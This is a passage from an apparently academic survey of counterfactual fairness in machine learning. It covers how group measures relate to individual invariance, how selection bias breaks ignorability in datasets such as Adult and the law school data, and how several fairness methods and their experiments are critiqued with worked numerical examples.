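Changing A would change nobody's outcome in World 1 and everybody's in World 2. Mixtures of the two also fit the data, so the share of people whose outcome would stay the same can be anything from 0 to 1, even though the outcome is independent of A.

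More generally, let p be the share of each group that the lender rejects, and λ the share of people it would reject whatever their A. The share whose outcome would stay the same is

$$1 - 2p + 2\lambda$$

where λ can lie anywhere between max(0, 2p − 1) and p. Only λ = p makes the outcome invariant for everyone. With p = 0.1 the share is at least 0.8, because the lender rejects only 10% of people in either world and so can change the outcome for at most 20%. That guarantee comes from the low rejection rate. Equal rates alone give none.

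Fawkes and Evans extend this to larger models. They prove that no set of independences implies any lower bound on how often a binary outcome, or a binary prediction computed from the features, would stay the same if the sensitive attribute were different. For discrete variables, they also prove that models with an invariant outcome have zero volume among the causal models that satisfy the required independences. They conclude that passing an independence test gives little assurance of invariance.

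### Three sources of bias and three group measures

Anthis and Veitch seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that in certain causal settings counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a group measure, and that the source of bias in the data determines which one. Their theorem assumes faithfulness and that A is exogenous, meaning that nothing confounds it with the features or the outcome. It also assumes that the association between A and Y is *purely spurious*, meaning that among people with the same A, everything X reveals about Y comes from the part of X that A does not affect.

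The assumption of a purely spurious association rules out many cases. For example, it fails when a school predicts grades from GPA and LSAT scores, because race affects both and they still predict grades among students of the same race.

If a prediction uses only the part of X that A does not affect, its relation to group measures depends on how that part is connected to A in the data. Anthis and Veitch work through three cases.

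With *measurement error*, A affects how people record the outcome. Suppose race has no effect on whether someone reoffends but affects whether the police report the crime and prosecutors pursue it. Race and the safe features then both influence the recorded outcome but are otherwise unconnected, so a fair prediction is independent of race and satisfies demographic parity. It doesn't satisfy equalized odds, because among people with no recorded offence, a group that the police watch less closely will include more actual offenders and so have higher predictions.

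With *selection on label*, the outcome and A both affect who enters the data. Suppose half of each group has a disease, and a fair predictor flags 80% of the people who have it and 20% of those who don't. The data includes only people who get lab work. Everyone in group 0 gets it, but in group 1 all of the sick people and only half of the healthy people do, so two-thirds of group 1's records belong to sick people. The predictor flags 50% of the records in group 0 and 60% in group 1, which violates demographic parity. But its error rates are the same in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds.

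With *selection on predictors*, the safe features and A both affect who is in the data. For example, a bank's customers might include people at most incomes from one group but only the richer members of another. If income determines the chance of repayment, customers with the same income repay at the same rate whatever their group, so predictions based on income are calibrated.

This last equivalence requires a predictor that keeps all the information about Y that the safe features contain. Suppose customers with low, middle and high incomes repay 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, and the predictor outputs only "low" or "not low". If the "not low" customers in one group are half middle-income and half high-income, 80% of them repay. If those in the other group are a quarter middle-income and three-quarters high-income, 85% do. The predictor is counterfactually fair, because A doesn't affect income,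 but it isn't calibrated. The proof fails in such cases because it substitutes the safe features for the prediction.

### The experiments on income data

Anthis and Veitch tested the theorem on the Adult income data with an artificial attribute A. They set A = 1 for half of the people and made A affect one feature by changing the race entry to "Other" for 80% of that half. They then introduced each kind of bias in turn. Their fair predictor runs an ordinary model, which uses X and A, on a person's features with each value of A and averages the predictions, weighted by group size. The gaps in the table are differences between groups for this predictor, and the last two columns give accuracy on the data without the bias.

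| Source of bias | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap | Accuracy of ordinary model | Accuracy of fair model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 | 80.3% | 82.0% |
| Selection on label | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 | 85.7% | 86.6% |
| Selection on predictors | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 | 87.0% | 87.0% |

In each row, the gap that the theorem predicts will be zero is close to zero, and the other two are much larger. An auditor who checked demographic parity in every dataset would have wrongly suspected the fair predictor of being unfair in two of the three datasets.

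Another theorem in the paper is that when the bias comes from selection on predictors, the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor is also the most accurate of all predictors on the unselected population. The same is true for selection on label if the outcome is equally common in both populations. This isn't guaranteed when the bias comes from measurement error, but the fair model was still more accurate than the ordinary one on unbiased data in that case. It was less accurate on the biased data, at 77.0% against 82.8%. A fairness rule can therefore appear to reduce accuracy just because the test data contain the bias.

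Anthis and Veitch built the sensitive attribute A and the biases themselves, so the data met the assumptions by design. They tested only whether a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies the matching group measure. They didn't test the disputed direction, which would have meant training a predictor to satisfy the group measure and then checking whether its individual predictions stayed the same when A was changed.

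### Cancelling effects

The two sets of results are compatible, because faithfulness rules out the cases that Fawkes and Evans rely on. In World 2, A affects every applicant, but as many would gain from a change in A as would lose, so the effects cancel exactly in the group rates. Under faithfulness, effects don't cancel in this way, so a prediction that is independent of A can't depend on anything A affects, except through a component that A doesn't affect.

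Researchers often assume faithfulness because exact cancellation would be an unlikely coincidence in a process that nobody designed. But training a predictor to satisfy parity favors cancellation. Silva compares this to building an unfaithful distribution on purpose. In the example where X = 2A + e, raising A by 1 adds 1 to 0.5X − A through X and subtracts 1 directly. The two effects cancel for every person because A adds the same 2 points to everyone's X. If A added 4 points for some people and none for others, the effects would cancel only on average.

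*Causal Fairness Analysis* contains a theorem suggesting that training for parity normally makes the effects of the sensitive attribute A offset one another without removing them. Plečko and Bareinboim consider linear causal models with randomly chosen coefficients, and in each one take the most accurate linear predictor with no parity gap. The direct, indirect and spurious effects of A on that predictor add up to zero, but they are almost never all zero.

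As the main use of their results, Anthis and Veitch suggest that developers achieve counterfactual fairness by identifying the source of bias, looking up the matching group measure, and enforcing it with existing tools, such as a penalty during training. But a penalty on the parity gap favors any predictor that closes the gap, including one that helps some members of a group at the expense of others. When all the features are discrete and descend from A, only constant predictors are counterfactually fair in almost every causal model. A useful predictor that satisfies parity in such a model must therefore rely on these gains and losses cancelling out.

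The theorem is more useful for auditing a model that was not trained to satisfy the measure. If the model's predictions are independent of A anyway, cancellation is a less likely, though still possible, explanation.

### What a group statistic can establish

A gap in approval rates is more informative than parity because, if ignorability holds, it sets a minimum on how many people A affects. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) re-examines admissions for autumn 1973, when Berkeley admitted about 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants to its graduate programmes and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants. Under ignorability, 44.2% of all applicants would have been admitted if they had all been men, and 34.6% if they had all been women. At least 9.6% would therefore have had a different decision if their sex had been different. The upper limit is 78.8%, which would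 require that no applicant would have been admitted both as a man and as a woman.

The gap doesn't show which applicants these were, or whether sex affected the decisions on their applications directly or only through their choice of department. If no hidden factor influences both the department and the decision, a difference between the sexes' admission rates within a department would show a direct effect. These within-department rates are the group statistic that matches a direct effect, and they did not differ significantly.

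Equal admission rates would not show that sex has no direct effect on the decision. In an example similar to one from Bhadane and colleagues, a committee admits applicants to two departments by tossing a fair coin for each applicant. It admits men in the first department and women in the second if the coin lands heads, and everyone else if it lands tails. Each department therefore admits half of its male applicants and half of its female applicants. Yet if an applicant's sex had been different, with the same department and coin toss, the decision would always have been reversed.

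Hidden factors weaken the evidence further. Technical skill, for example, could influence both where people apply and whether they get in. Admission rates within departments can then differ without discrimination, or match despite it. Bhadane and colleagues show that the data must still satisfy one constraint if sex has no direct effect on admission. For any department, the share of men who apply there and get in plus the share of women who apply there and are turned down can't exceed 1, because no one would apply there and get in as a man but apply there and be turned down as a woman. The same holds with the sexes swapped.

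They checked this constraint on the six largest departments by drawing a million sets of probabilities consistent with the data, and found no violation. They conclude that the data can't determine whether the decisions were fair. But the constraint is hard to violate. If every department attracts less than half of the applicants of each sex, the shares can't exceed 1 whatever the committee does.

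## When the people in the data were selected

The link from counterfactual fairness to demographic parity depends on ignorability, the assumption that the men in the data, had they been women, would look like the women in the data. This is plausible for a whole country, but a dataset usually covers only people who applied for something, held a job or came into contact with the police. Fawkes and colleagues argue that sex often affects who is included, so ignorability can fail in a dataset even if it holds in the population.

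They give the example of a law school dataset from the 1950s, when few women had access to higher education. Most of the men who went to college then would not have gone if they had been born female, so they would have had no GPA. Yet a causal model fitted to applicants gives every man a GPA in the counterfactual world, because every applicant has one.

### How a higher bar breaks ignorability

Suppose discrimination at school lowers every woman's test score by 10 points, so a man scores e and a woman scores e − 10. The noise term e takes the values 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 equally often in both sexes. Men apply to law school if they score at least 60. Women get less encouragement and apply only if they score at least 70.

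| e | Score as a man | Applies as a man | Score as a woman | Applies as a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | no | 40 | no |
| 60 | 60 | yes | 50 | no |
| 70 | 70 | yes | 60 | no |
| 80 | 80 | yes | 70 | yes |
| 90 | 90 | yes | 80 | yes |

Ignorability holds in the population. Women average 60 and would have averaged 70 as men, which is the men's actual average. Every woman who applied has an e of 80 or 90, and these women average 75 but would have averaged 85 as men. The men who applied also average 75, so an analyst who sees only applicants would wrongly conclude that sex has no effect on the average score.

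This can happen even if the threshold is the same for women and men. If both applied only with scores of at least 60, female applicants would average 70 and male applicants 75, and the analyst would estimate that being a woman lowers the score by 5 points instead of 10.

The causal graph contains sex → score ← e and sex → application ← score. Sex and e are independent in the population, but both affect who applies. A woman who applied despite losing 10 points and facing a higher bar must have had a high e, so sex and e are correlated among applicants, although the usual model assumes they are independent.

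### What selection has to look like

Let S = 1 if a person is in the dataset. Call a causal model *standard* if it fits the data, nothing in it causes A, and its noise terms are independent. Fawkes and colleagues assume that ignorability holds in the population. They prove that some standard model then gives the right counterfactuals for the people in the dataset if and only if X(a) is independent of A among those people, for every a. They also show that this is the same as requiring

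$$\frac{q_a}{r_a} = \frac{q_{a'}}{r_{a'}}$$

for people with any actual features x and attribute a. Here $q_a$ is the chance that such a person enters the dataset, $q_{a'}$ is the chance that they would have entered it with attribute a′ instead, and $r_a$ and $r_{a'}$ are the shares of the two groups that enter it.

Each side of the equation divides a person's chance of entering the dataset by a group's entry rate, using the person's actual attribute on the left and the other attribute on the right. Selection must therefore also be counterfactually fair, except that it may favour one group by the same factor for everybody. For example, ignorability would still hold if everyone with an e of at least 60 would apply if they were a man, and would have a 50% chance of applying if they were a woman, whatever their e.

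The condition doesn't hold in the example, where four-fifths of men and two-fifths of women apply. For a man who scored 60, the left side is 1/0.8 = 1.25. If he had been a woman, he would have scored 50 and not applied, so the right side is 0.

Fawkes (2025), in *Data Quality in Causal Machine Learning with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis that includes the 2022 paper, lists three situations in which an analyst could defend the assumption:

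1. The dataset leaves nobody out, as in a census.
2. Selection does not depend on A, or does not depend on the features a person would have under a given A. A random sample meets this condition.
3. Selection depends on both, but the effects cancel exactly, which violates faithfulness.

Law school applicants are neither a census nor a random sample, because the chance of applying depends on GPA and LSAT scores. The only remaining possibility is exact cancellation, which Fawkes and colleagues see no obvious reason to expect.

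Cancellation is more believable when somebody designs the selection. If a college admitted the top 80% of each sex by test score, it would take everyone in the example with an e of at least 60, regardless of sex, and ignorability would hold among its students. This works only if each person would have the same rank in the other group. It also doesn't cover the people who choose to apply to law school, because nobody designs that pool.

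### Testing a dataset

The condition on selection also gives a test. It implies that if a woman with features x had been a man, her chance of being in the dataset would have been her actual chance multiplied by the men's entry rate and divided by the women's. No chance can exceed 1, so her actual chance can't exceed the women's entry rate divided by the men's. If the chance for women with some set of features exceeds that limit, no standard model has the right counterfactuals.

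An analyst can compute this ratio without knowing either entry rate, from the proportions of women and men in the dataset and in the population:

$$\frac{P(S = 1 \mid \text{female})}{P(S = 1 \mid \text{male})} = \frac{P(\text{female} \mid S = 1)\,P(\text{male})}{P(\text{male} \mid S = 1)\,P(\text{female})}$$

In the example the limit is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Women who score 70 or more are certain to apply, so the test detects the problem. Fawkes and colleagues calculate the limit for three datasets that researchers often use:

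| Dataset | Highest chance of inclusion that a standard model allows for any woman |
|---|---|
| Adult | 0.475 |
| Law school | 0.753 |
| German Credit | 0.421 |

The Adult dataset fails the test. Its creators kept everyone in the census records who met fixed rules, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100 a year. A woman in the census who meets the rules therefore has a probability of 1 of being included, well above 0.475. For this to fit a standard model, her probability of being included had she been a man would have to be about 2.1, which is impossible. So if ignorability holds in the population, no standard model of the Adult data can have the right counterfactuals for sex, whatever the true causal model is. Fawkes and colleagues argue that anyone who rejects ignorability in the population has even less reason to assume it in a dataset.

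The law school dataset is harder to judge because it doesn't include the women who never went to law school. It would fail if women with some combination of GPA and LSAT score had more than a 75.3% chance of being in the data. That seems possible for women with very high LSAT scores, since people rarely take the exam unless they plan to go to law school, but checking would require records of everyone who took the exam.

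Fawkes and colleagues point out that passing the test is not good evidence for a standard model. For example, if a dataset is a small random sample of the people who qualify for it, everyone's chance of inclusion is tiny, so the dataset will always pass. An analyst can avoid this by testing the rule for who qualifies, because sampling at random from those people doesn't affect whether ignorability holds.

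### Parity without fairness

Some causal model may still give the right counterfactuals for a dataset that fails, but its noise terms will depend on A. Fawkes and colleagues describe two consequences. Variables that look unconnected in the graph may be correlated in the data, so standard results about causal graphs may not hold. Analysts also can no longer use one group's actual features to infer what the other group would have looked like.

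Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity then no longer imply each other. In the example, a model that predicts e is counterfactually fair, since changing a person's sex doesn't change e. But its predictions average 75 for the men who applied and 85 for the women, so it violates parity among applicants. A truly fair predictor is guaranteed to satisfy parity in the dataset only if ignorability still holds after selection, although some, such as one that gives everyone the same score, satisfy it anyway. This fits Anthis and Veitch's theorem, in which the group measure that matches counterfactual fairness depends on how people entered the data.

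Now suppose the school fits a standard model that matches people by rank, and admits the top half of each sex. It admits men who scored 80 or 90 and women who scored 80. This satisfies parity, and it is counterfactually fair according to the fitted model, which matches women in the lower half of female applicants with men in the lower half of male applicants. But the rejected women scored 70, and if they had been men, they would have scored 80 and been admitted.

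Selection can also cause errors in algorithms that learn causal graphs. Score and sex are uncorrelated among the applicants, so an algorithm that tests only for correlation could class the score as a non-descendant of sex and treat it as safe. Zuo and colleagues assume there is no selection bias, which rules this out.

### The applicant with a disability

Fawkes and colleagues also use an example in which the sensitive attribute is a severe disability that, on average, halves the time a person can work or study each day. Someone with the disability who finishes college, takes the LSAT and does well enough to apply to law school is probably exceptional, and without the disability would probably have outperformed most other applicants. But a standard model assumes that applicants with the disability would, without it, look like the applicants who don't have it. A predictor that is fair according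 to that model would treat this person like an average applicant without the disability, which seems unfair.

This example puzzled Silva, who argues that counterfactual fairness would reward the applicant. Suppose the disability never raises anyone's score, and the prediction rises with both the score a person would get with the disability and the score they would get without it. Take two applicants with the same actual score, only one of whom has the disability. The applicant with the disability would have scored at least as high without it, and the other applicant would have scored no higher with it. The applicant with the disability therefore has at least as high a score as the other applicant in both cases, and so gets at least as high a prediction.

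This argument is valid, but it doesn't determine how much credit the applicant gets. Suppose the disability costs 20 points, and applicants with it average 70 while the others average 75, because only the strongest people with the disability apply. A standard additive model would estimate the cost at 5 points. Consider two applicants who both scored 70, and let the prediction be the average of a person's two scores:

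| Assumed cost of the disability | Prediction for the applicant with it | Prediction for the applicant without it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points (true) | (70 + 90)/2 = 80 | (50 + 70)/2 = 60 |
| 5 points (estimated from applicants) | (70 + 75)/2 = 72.5 | (65 + 70)/2 = 67.5 |

Silva's inequality holds in both rows, but in the second the applicant with the disability gets only a quarter of the lead they deserve.

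If selection were so strong that applicants with the disability averaged 80 and the others still averaged 75, a standard model couldn't satisfy Silva's assumption. Ignorability would imply that applicants with the disability would have averaged 75 without it, so removing it would have lowered some of their scores. To keep Silva's assumption, the analyst would have to let the noise depend on the disability, which a standard model doesn't allow.

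So the example from Fawkes and colleagues is a good objection to the models that researchers usually fit, but not to the definition of counterfactual fairness, which Silva defends successfully. Silva agrees that selection bias is extremely important and thinks their paper should have gone further by also discussing what happens when the way people are selected changes between training a model and using it.

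Silva thinks a better objection to counterfactual fairness in this case is that the disability will still make studying harder after the applicant enrols, so a school that admits them based on their counterfactual scores may be setting them up to fail. Silva answers that institutions should share the burden of failure, for instance by letting such students transfer quickly to a programme that suits them better.

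### Changing the attribute after selection

One way to avoid the problem is to consider a hypothetical change that happens after selection. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) asks whether people who had been arrested would still have been charged if their race had been different when the charging decision was made. This change comes after the arrest, so it can't affect who was arrested. The paper argues that this question closely matches the legal concept of disparate treatment. An analyst still has to adjust for other differences between arrested people of different races that affect the decision to charge.

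This is a sensible way to study a prosecutor's decisions, but it leaves out any discrimination in the arrests. The law school equivalent would be to change the applicant's sex when the admissions office opens the file. The GPA and LSAT score would stay the same, so a model that used only those two numbers would pass. Kusner and colleagues designed counterfactual fairness to remove earlier influences on those numbers as well.

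*A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (Zhao, Keele and colleagues, 2020) shows how much this choice can matter. Police records omit some encounters between police and civilians. According to the paper's reanalysis, an estimate that ignores this may severely understate the racial disparity in police violence. The reason could be similar to the one in the test score example. If police stop minority civilians on weaker grounds, the records contain more minority civilians who pose no threat, and equal rates of force per stop could hide unequal treatment.

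An experiment on people already in the data has the same limit. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025) notes that even a randomised trial within a selected subgroup can't fully remove selection bias, because selection determined who entered the subgroup.

Fawkes now thinks the 2022 paper's main limitation is that it doesn't specify the change precisely. Correcting for the effects of gender since birth may be very different from correcting for its effects during a hiring process. Fawkes adds that for some kinds of change, it may no longer be true that the protected attribute affects almost all of a person's traits.

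### Modelling the selected group

*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (Chen, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) describes how to turn a causal model of a population into one of a selected group. The equations stay the same, but the noise terms now have the distribution found among the people selected. For the law school applicants, a woman's score is still e − 10, but e is now 80 or 90 for women and 60 to 90 for men. The causal graph shows this with a two-headed arrow between sex and score, the symbol also used for a hidden common cause. An analyst can therefore apply many existing methods for hidden common causes to selected data without knowing exactly how the selection worked.

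Chen and colleagues warn that the order of selection and intervention matters when the variable being changed affects selection. If we make everyone in the example female and then let them apply, the applicants average 75. If we take the people who actually applied and then make them all female, they average about 68.3, because this group includes people who would not have applied as women. To avoid confusion, Chen and colleagues choose not to intervene on variables that affect selection, which here would include sex.

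Counterfactual fairness is about the people in the dataset, so the second order is the right one for it. Some of the resulting comparisons are odd. The man who scored 60 would not have applied as a woman, so his counterfactual prediction is for an application that the school would never have received. The second order is also difficult to use in practice, because the two-headed arrow shows only that sex and e may be correlated among applicants, and data on applicants alone can't determine how strongly.

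### How common the problem is

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, found selection bias in 85% of the standard fairness benchmark datasets that are connected with a real decision. For example, lenders observe defaults only among people they lent to, and universities observe grades only among students they admitted. According to the paper, the protected attribute almost always affects who is included in such a dataset.

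Whether a dataset is biased also depends on which population the analyst cares about. This population should at least include the people on whom the model will be used, but there can be reasons to choose a wider one. For example, if a company has a reputation for rejecting women, few women may apply, and the company could look fair if the analyst compares the people it hires only with those who applied.

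*The Fragility of Fairness* also calculates how much a fairness measurement could change if it included the people missing from the dataset. It measures counterfactual unfairness as the share of people whose prediction would change if their sensitive attribute changed. Suppose this share is 5% in a dataset that covers 80% of the population. The share in the whole population could then be anything from 4%, if nobody outside the dataset is affected, to 24%, if everybody outside it is. But the calculation assumes that the 5% figure is correct, and the 2022 paper shows why a model fitted to selected data may produce the wrong figure.

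Some properties of a model carry over from a selected sample to the population. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) considers selection that depends only on the features X and the attribute A, when people with the same features have the same average outcome in every group. In that case, the best model that uses only X in the selected sample is also the best for every group in the full population. Its average performance can still differ between the sample and the population, and between groups. But this result concerns accuracy and doesn't show what anyone's features would have been with a different A.

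The Berkeley admissions data may have the same problem. The lower limit of 9.6% on the share of applicants whose decision depended on their sex assumes ignorability among applicants, and only about half as many women as men applied. If the women who applied were unusually strong candidates, this limit could be wrong. Bhadane and colleagues note that their dataset covers only six of the 85 departments, and that hidden selection could link sex to other variables. But they argue that their conclusion, that the data can't determine whether the decisions were fair, would still hold. Allowing for selection only adds to the causal models that could explain the data, and some of the models they already considered explain it without any unfairness.

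## Methods that allow the sensitive attribute to have causes

Sample selection can make the sensitive attribute A statistically dependent on the noise terms even if nothing causes A. They are also dependent when A and the features share a hidden cause, as religion and test scores did in the birthplace example. In both cases, an analyst can no longer use one group's actual records to show what the other group's records would have been, and has to get the counterfactuals another way.

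### Cutting the arrows into A

*A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* gives marital status as an example of a sensitive attribute with a cause. Gender affects it, since there are more widows than widowers. The paper sets out the usual way to compute a counterfactual in four steps:

1. Give the sensitive attribute its new value.
2. Keep every other variable that has no causes in the graph at its actual value.
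3. Erase all the arrows that enter the sensitive attribute.
4. Recompute everything else from these values.

The third step changes nothing if A is a root node, but it matters for marital status. Suppose a bank wants to know how it would have treated a married man if he had been widowed. Most widowed applicants are women, so the average result for widowed applicants partly reflects how the bank treats women. Erasing the arrow from gender to marital status lets the analyst change the man's marital status without changing his gender.

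The proof system itself departs from the fourth step. In its worked example, a married man with a PhD, an income of 65,000 and five years of experience has a 60% chance of getting a loan. Marital status affects income and experience in the assumed graph, so the system deletes both entries, changes "married" to "divorced" and runs the classifier on the remaining data. His chance of a loan is still 60%, so the classifier passes.

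This doesn't require knowing any equations, but it can give a wrong answer. Suppose divorce would have lowered the man's income only to 64,000, which hardly affects his chance of a loan. A classifier that isn't given his income might treat him as an average earner and give him a much lower chance. The check would then show a large gap that comes mostly from the missing entry.

For whole groups, the change to the computation is easy to write down. If Z stands for the recorded causes of A and there are no hidden ones, setting everyone's A to a gives

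$$P(Y_a = y) = \sum_z P(y \mid a, z)\,P(z)$$

while looking only at people who already have A = a replaces P(z) with P(z | a). In the birthplace example, people from region 1 average 10 on the test and people from region 0 average 0, whatever their religion. If everyone had religion 1, half would still come from each region and the average would be 5. The people who actually have religion 1 average 8.

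If nobody recorded birthplace, the analyst can't use the formula. The averages would be 8 and 2 whether religion added 6 points, 3 points or none, so the effect of religion is not identifiable. Counterfactuals for individuals have the same problem, because a person's religion is now evidence about their noise terms and the analyst can't tell from the data how strong that evidence is.

### Splitting a gap into three parts

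When the causes of A are measured, an analyst can work out how much of a gap between groups is due to A. Plečko and Bareinboim's standard fairness model is a template for doing this. It sorts the variables into four categories: the sensitive attribute A, the outcome Y, the mediators W, which are affected by A and affect Y, and the confounders Z, which are associated with A but not affected by it. A two-headed arrow joins A and Z, so the analyst doesn't need to decide whether Z causes A or they share a hidden cause. The analyst also doesn't need to specify the arrows within Z or within W. The model does assume that no other hidden factor links variables in different categories.

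The observed gap between groups then has three parts:

- The *direct effect* is the change in Y when A changes but the mediators keep the values they had.
- The *indirect effect* is the change in Y when A stays the same but the mediators take the values they would have had under the other A.
- The *spurious effect* is the rest of the gap, which A did not cause.

All three are identifiable under the model. The direct effect, for example, is

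$$\sum_{z,w} \big[P(y \mid a_1, z, w) - P(y \mid a_0, z, w)\big]\,P(w \mid a_0, z)\,P(z)$$

which compares people who have the same confounders and mediators but a different A.

Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, built a tool that computes these effects and has a language model write up the results. They tested it on the Adult income data, with gender as the sensitive attribute. With education as the confounder and working hours as the mediator, women were about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and the direct effect accounted for about 16 of those points. When they instead used relationship status and native country as confounders, and working hours and occupation as mediators, the gap was 17.4 points, of which 16.8 were spurious. Relationship status accounted for nearly all of the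 spurious part, and Berarducci and colleagues concluded that there was no substantial discrimination.

The second result is not credible. The relationship column in the Adult data lists husbands and wives separately, so it reveals the sex of most married people. The formula requires comparing men and women with the same relationship status, but almost no women are listed as husbands. Sex also affects whether someone is a husband or a wife, so the variable doesn't belong among the confounders. Including a descendant of A in Z counts part of A's effect as "spurious". The template saves the analyst from drawing a full graph, but the result can depend entirely on how the analyst assigns columns to its categories.

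### Effects that cancel

Plečko and Bareinboim also argue that counterfactual fairness misses things that their decomposition catches. Silva discusses their example, in which A is an employee's gender (0 or 1), X is performance and Y is salary:

$$X = -A + U_x, \qquad Y = A + X + U_y$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = U_x + U_y, so changing an employee's gender would not change their salary. But an employee with U_x = 3 and U_y = 0 would earn 3 with either gender, while performing at level 3 with gender 0 and only level 2 with gender 1. The direct effect of gender on salary is +1 and the indirect effect is −1, so they cancel and a test of the total effect doesn't detect either.

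Silva replies that the example contains no prediction, because salary here is an existing outcome. Counterfactual fairness was meant for choosing what information a predictor may use. A fair predictor of salary would be U_x, which equals A + X and uses A only to remove A's effect on performance. Anyone who thinks the difference in performance is legitimate should choose a path-specific version of the requirement, which would let the predictor use X as it is.

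Plečko and Bareinboim question whether the definition concerns individuals or averages. Silva answers that both distributions in the definition describe the same person, given that person's actual record. By contrast, comparing people who have the same X after an intervention on A compares two different groups, because one person would generally not have the same X under both values of A. The definition can miss a change in someone's prediction only in contrived models, such as one that swaps one source of random noise for another when A changes, and Silva sees no point in guarding against those.

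Silva's defence works for someone building a predictor, but auditors also apply the definition to existing scores, and for them the criticism holds. An effect of zero can result from two effects that cancel, and if A has causes, there can also be a large spurious gap between groups even when the effect is zero.

### Assuming a strength for the hidden cause

When a confounder is hidden, an analyst can assume how strong it is and work out the consequences. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, do this for hidden causes that link the features to each other. In the law school data, they assume that race affects GPA and LSAT scores and that GPA affects the LSAT score. Their procedure compares two models:

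1. Fit a model in which the errors in GPA and LSAT are independent, and train a fair predictor on the residuals.
2. Fit a second model with the same arrows, but in which the two errors have a chosen correlation p.
3. Use the second model to compute each student's record with a different race.
4. Run the predictor on the actual and counterfactual records, and average the squared differences.

The data can't determine p, so they repeat this for many values. An expert must then judge whether a correlation large enough to cause serious unfairness is plausible. With more than two features, making every correlation as strong as possible doesn't always produce the worst case, so they search over sets of correlations. They illustrate this with a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, predicting health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation.

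In the law school data, unfairness rose sharply as p moved away from zero, levelled off between about 0.1 and 0.9, and rose again near 1. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the first rise was caused by a slightly wrong model and the second by numerical instability.

Much of the remaining unfairness may also come from the fitting, because this kind of confounding can be harmless. Suppose GPA = A + e and LSAT = A + GPA + 0.5e + v, where e and v are independent normal errors. An analyst who ignores the shared e and regresses LSAT on A and GPA gets 0.5A + 1.5 GPA instead of A + GPA. A student with A = 0, e = 2 and v = 1 has a GPA of 2 and an LSAT of 4, so the LSAT residual is 4 − 3 = 1. With A = 1, the same student would have had a GPA of 3 and an LSAT of 6, and the residual would still have been 6 − 0.5 − 4.5 = 1. The GPA residual doesn't change either, so a predictor that uses the two residuals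 is still fair. The errors in the two coefficients cancel because nothing confounds A itself. The actual and counterfactual predictions differ only if the fitted equations aren't flexible enough to capture the correlation that e creates.

Kilbertus and colleagues report that ordinary predictors, with or without race as an input, were less fair than their fair predictor at every value of p. But they scored the ordinary predictors by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's, rather than by how much the predictions would change with race, so the two kinds of predictor weren't scored on the same measure. The method also assumes additive, normally distributed errors.

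A hidden cause of A is a more direct problem. In the example with the missing birthplace, the analyst sees a gap of 6 points between religions and uses the adjusted score T − 6A. If c of those points come from a hidden cause, religion adds only 6 − c, so changing someone's religion moves their adjusted score by c points, and the adjustment is fair only if c = 0. Bhadane and colleagues mention 2024 work by Schröder and others that carries out sensitivity analysis for hidden confounding of the sensitive attribute.

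### Learning the hidden cause from data

In *Towards Counterfactual Fairness through Auxiliary Variables*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2024) try to estimate the causes of the sensitive attribute A. They object that most existing methods assume it has none, and point out that one can partly infer a population's racial make-up from where people live. Their method, EXOC, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, adds a hidden variable S′ that causes both A and the outcome, alongside the hidden knowledge variable K from the law school model. It also uses a second hidden variable, S″, and penalises the distance between S′ and S″ during training. A heavier penalty makes the predictions fairer but less accurate.

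The tests of EXOC used race as the sensitive attribute. Unfairness in the table measures how much the distribution of predictions differs between counterfactual versions of the data. CLAIRE is an earlier method that trains on added counterfactual records.

| Method | Law school error (RMSE) | Law school unfairness | Adult accuracy | Adult unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.883 | 574.0 | 79.1% | 78.4 |
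| CLAIRE | 0.910 | 7.9 | 73.7% | 5.1 |
| Fair K | 0.904 | 5.3 | 72.7% | 4.4 |
| EXOC | 0.902 | 4.7 | 74.8% | 3.9 |
| Constant prediction | 0.940 | 0 | 72.4% | 0 |

On the law school data, EXOC's error is lower than Fair K's, but by less than the variation between runs. On the Adult data, EXOC is 2.1 percentage points more accurate than Fair K and somewhat fairer. It is still 4.3 points less accurate than the full model, and only 2.4 points more accurate than a constant prediction. Doubling the penalty on synthetic law school data cut unfairness from 4.5 to 1.3 and raised the error from 0.875 to 0.909.

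It is doubtful that these gains come from allowing A to have a cause. Tian and colleagues measured unfairness using counterfactual records from an autoencoder, which they trained to keep its hidden variables free of A's influence. That is close to the usual assumption that A is unrelated to the noise, so the test can't show whether dropping the assumption helped. Their theoretical argument is similarly weak because it counts the effect of race on the outcome against Fair K, even though Fair K's predictor doesn't take race as an input.

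EXOC also brings back the loophole that ancestral closure was supposed to remove. S′ is a non-descendant of A, so a counterfactually fair model may use it freely, just as the model 10G could use birthplace. But EXOC infers S′ partly from A. If S′ is little more than a proxy for race, a model could use it to treat racial groups differently and still meet the definition.

### Bounds for the COMPAS score

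Another option is to assume nothing about the hidden causes and report the full range of answers that fit the data. Hidden causes produce this range even when the graph is fully known, whereas the bounds discussed earlier for partly known graphs came from not knowing which way the arrows point.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, published in October 2025, computes such ranges for the COMPAS risk score for reoffending. The method learns a graph with an algorithm that allows for hidden common causes, then draws thousands of random causal models that have this graph and fit the data. It calculates the effect of A in each model and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of these effects.

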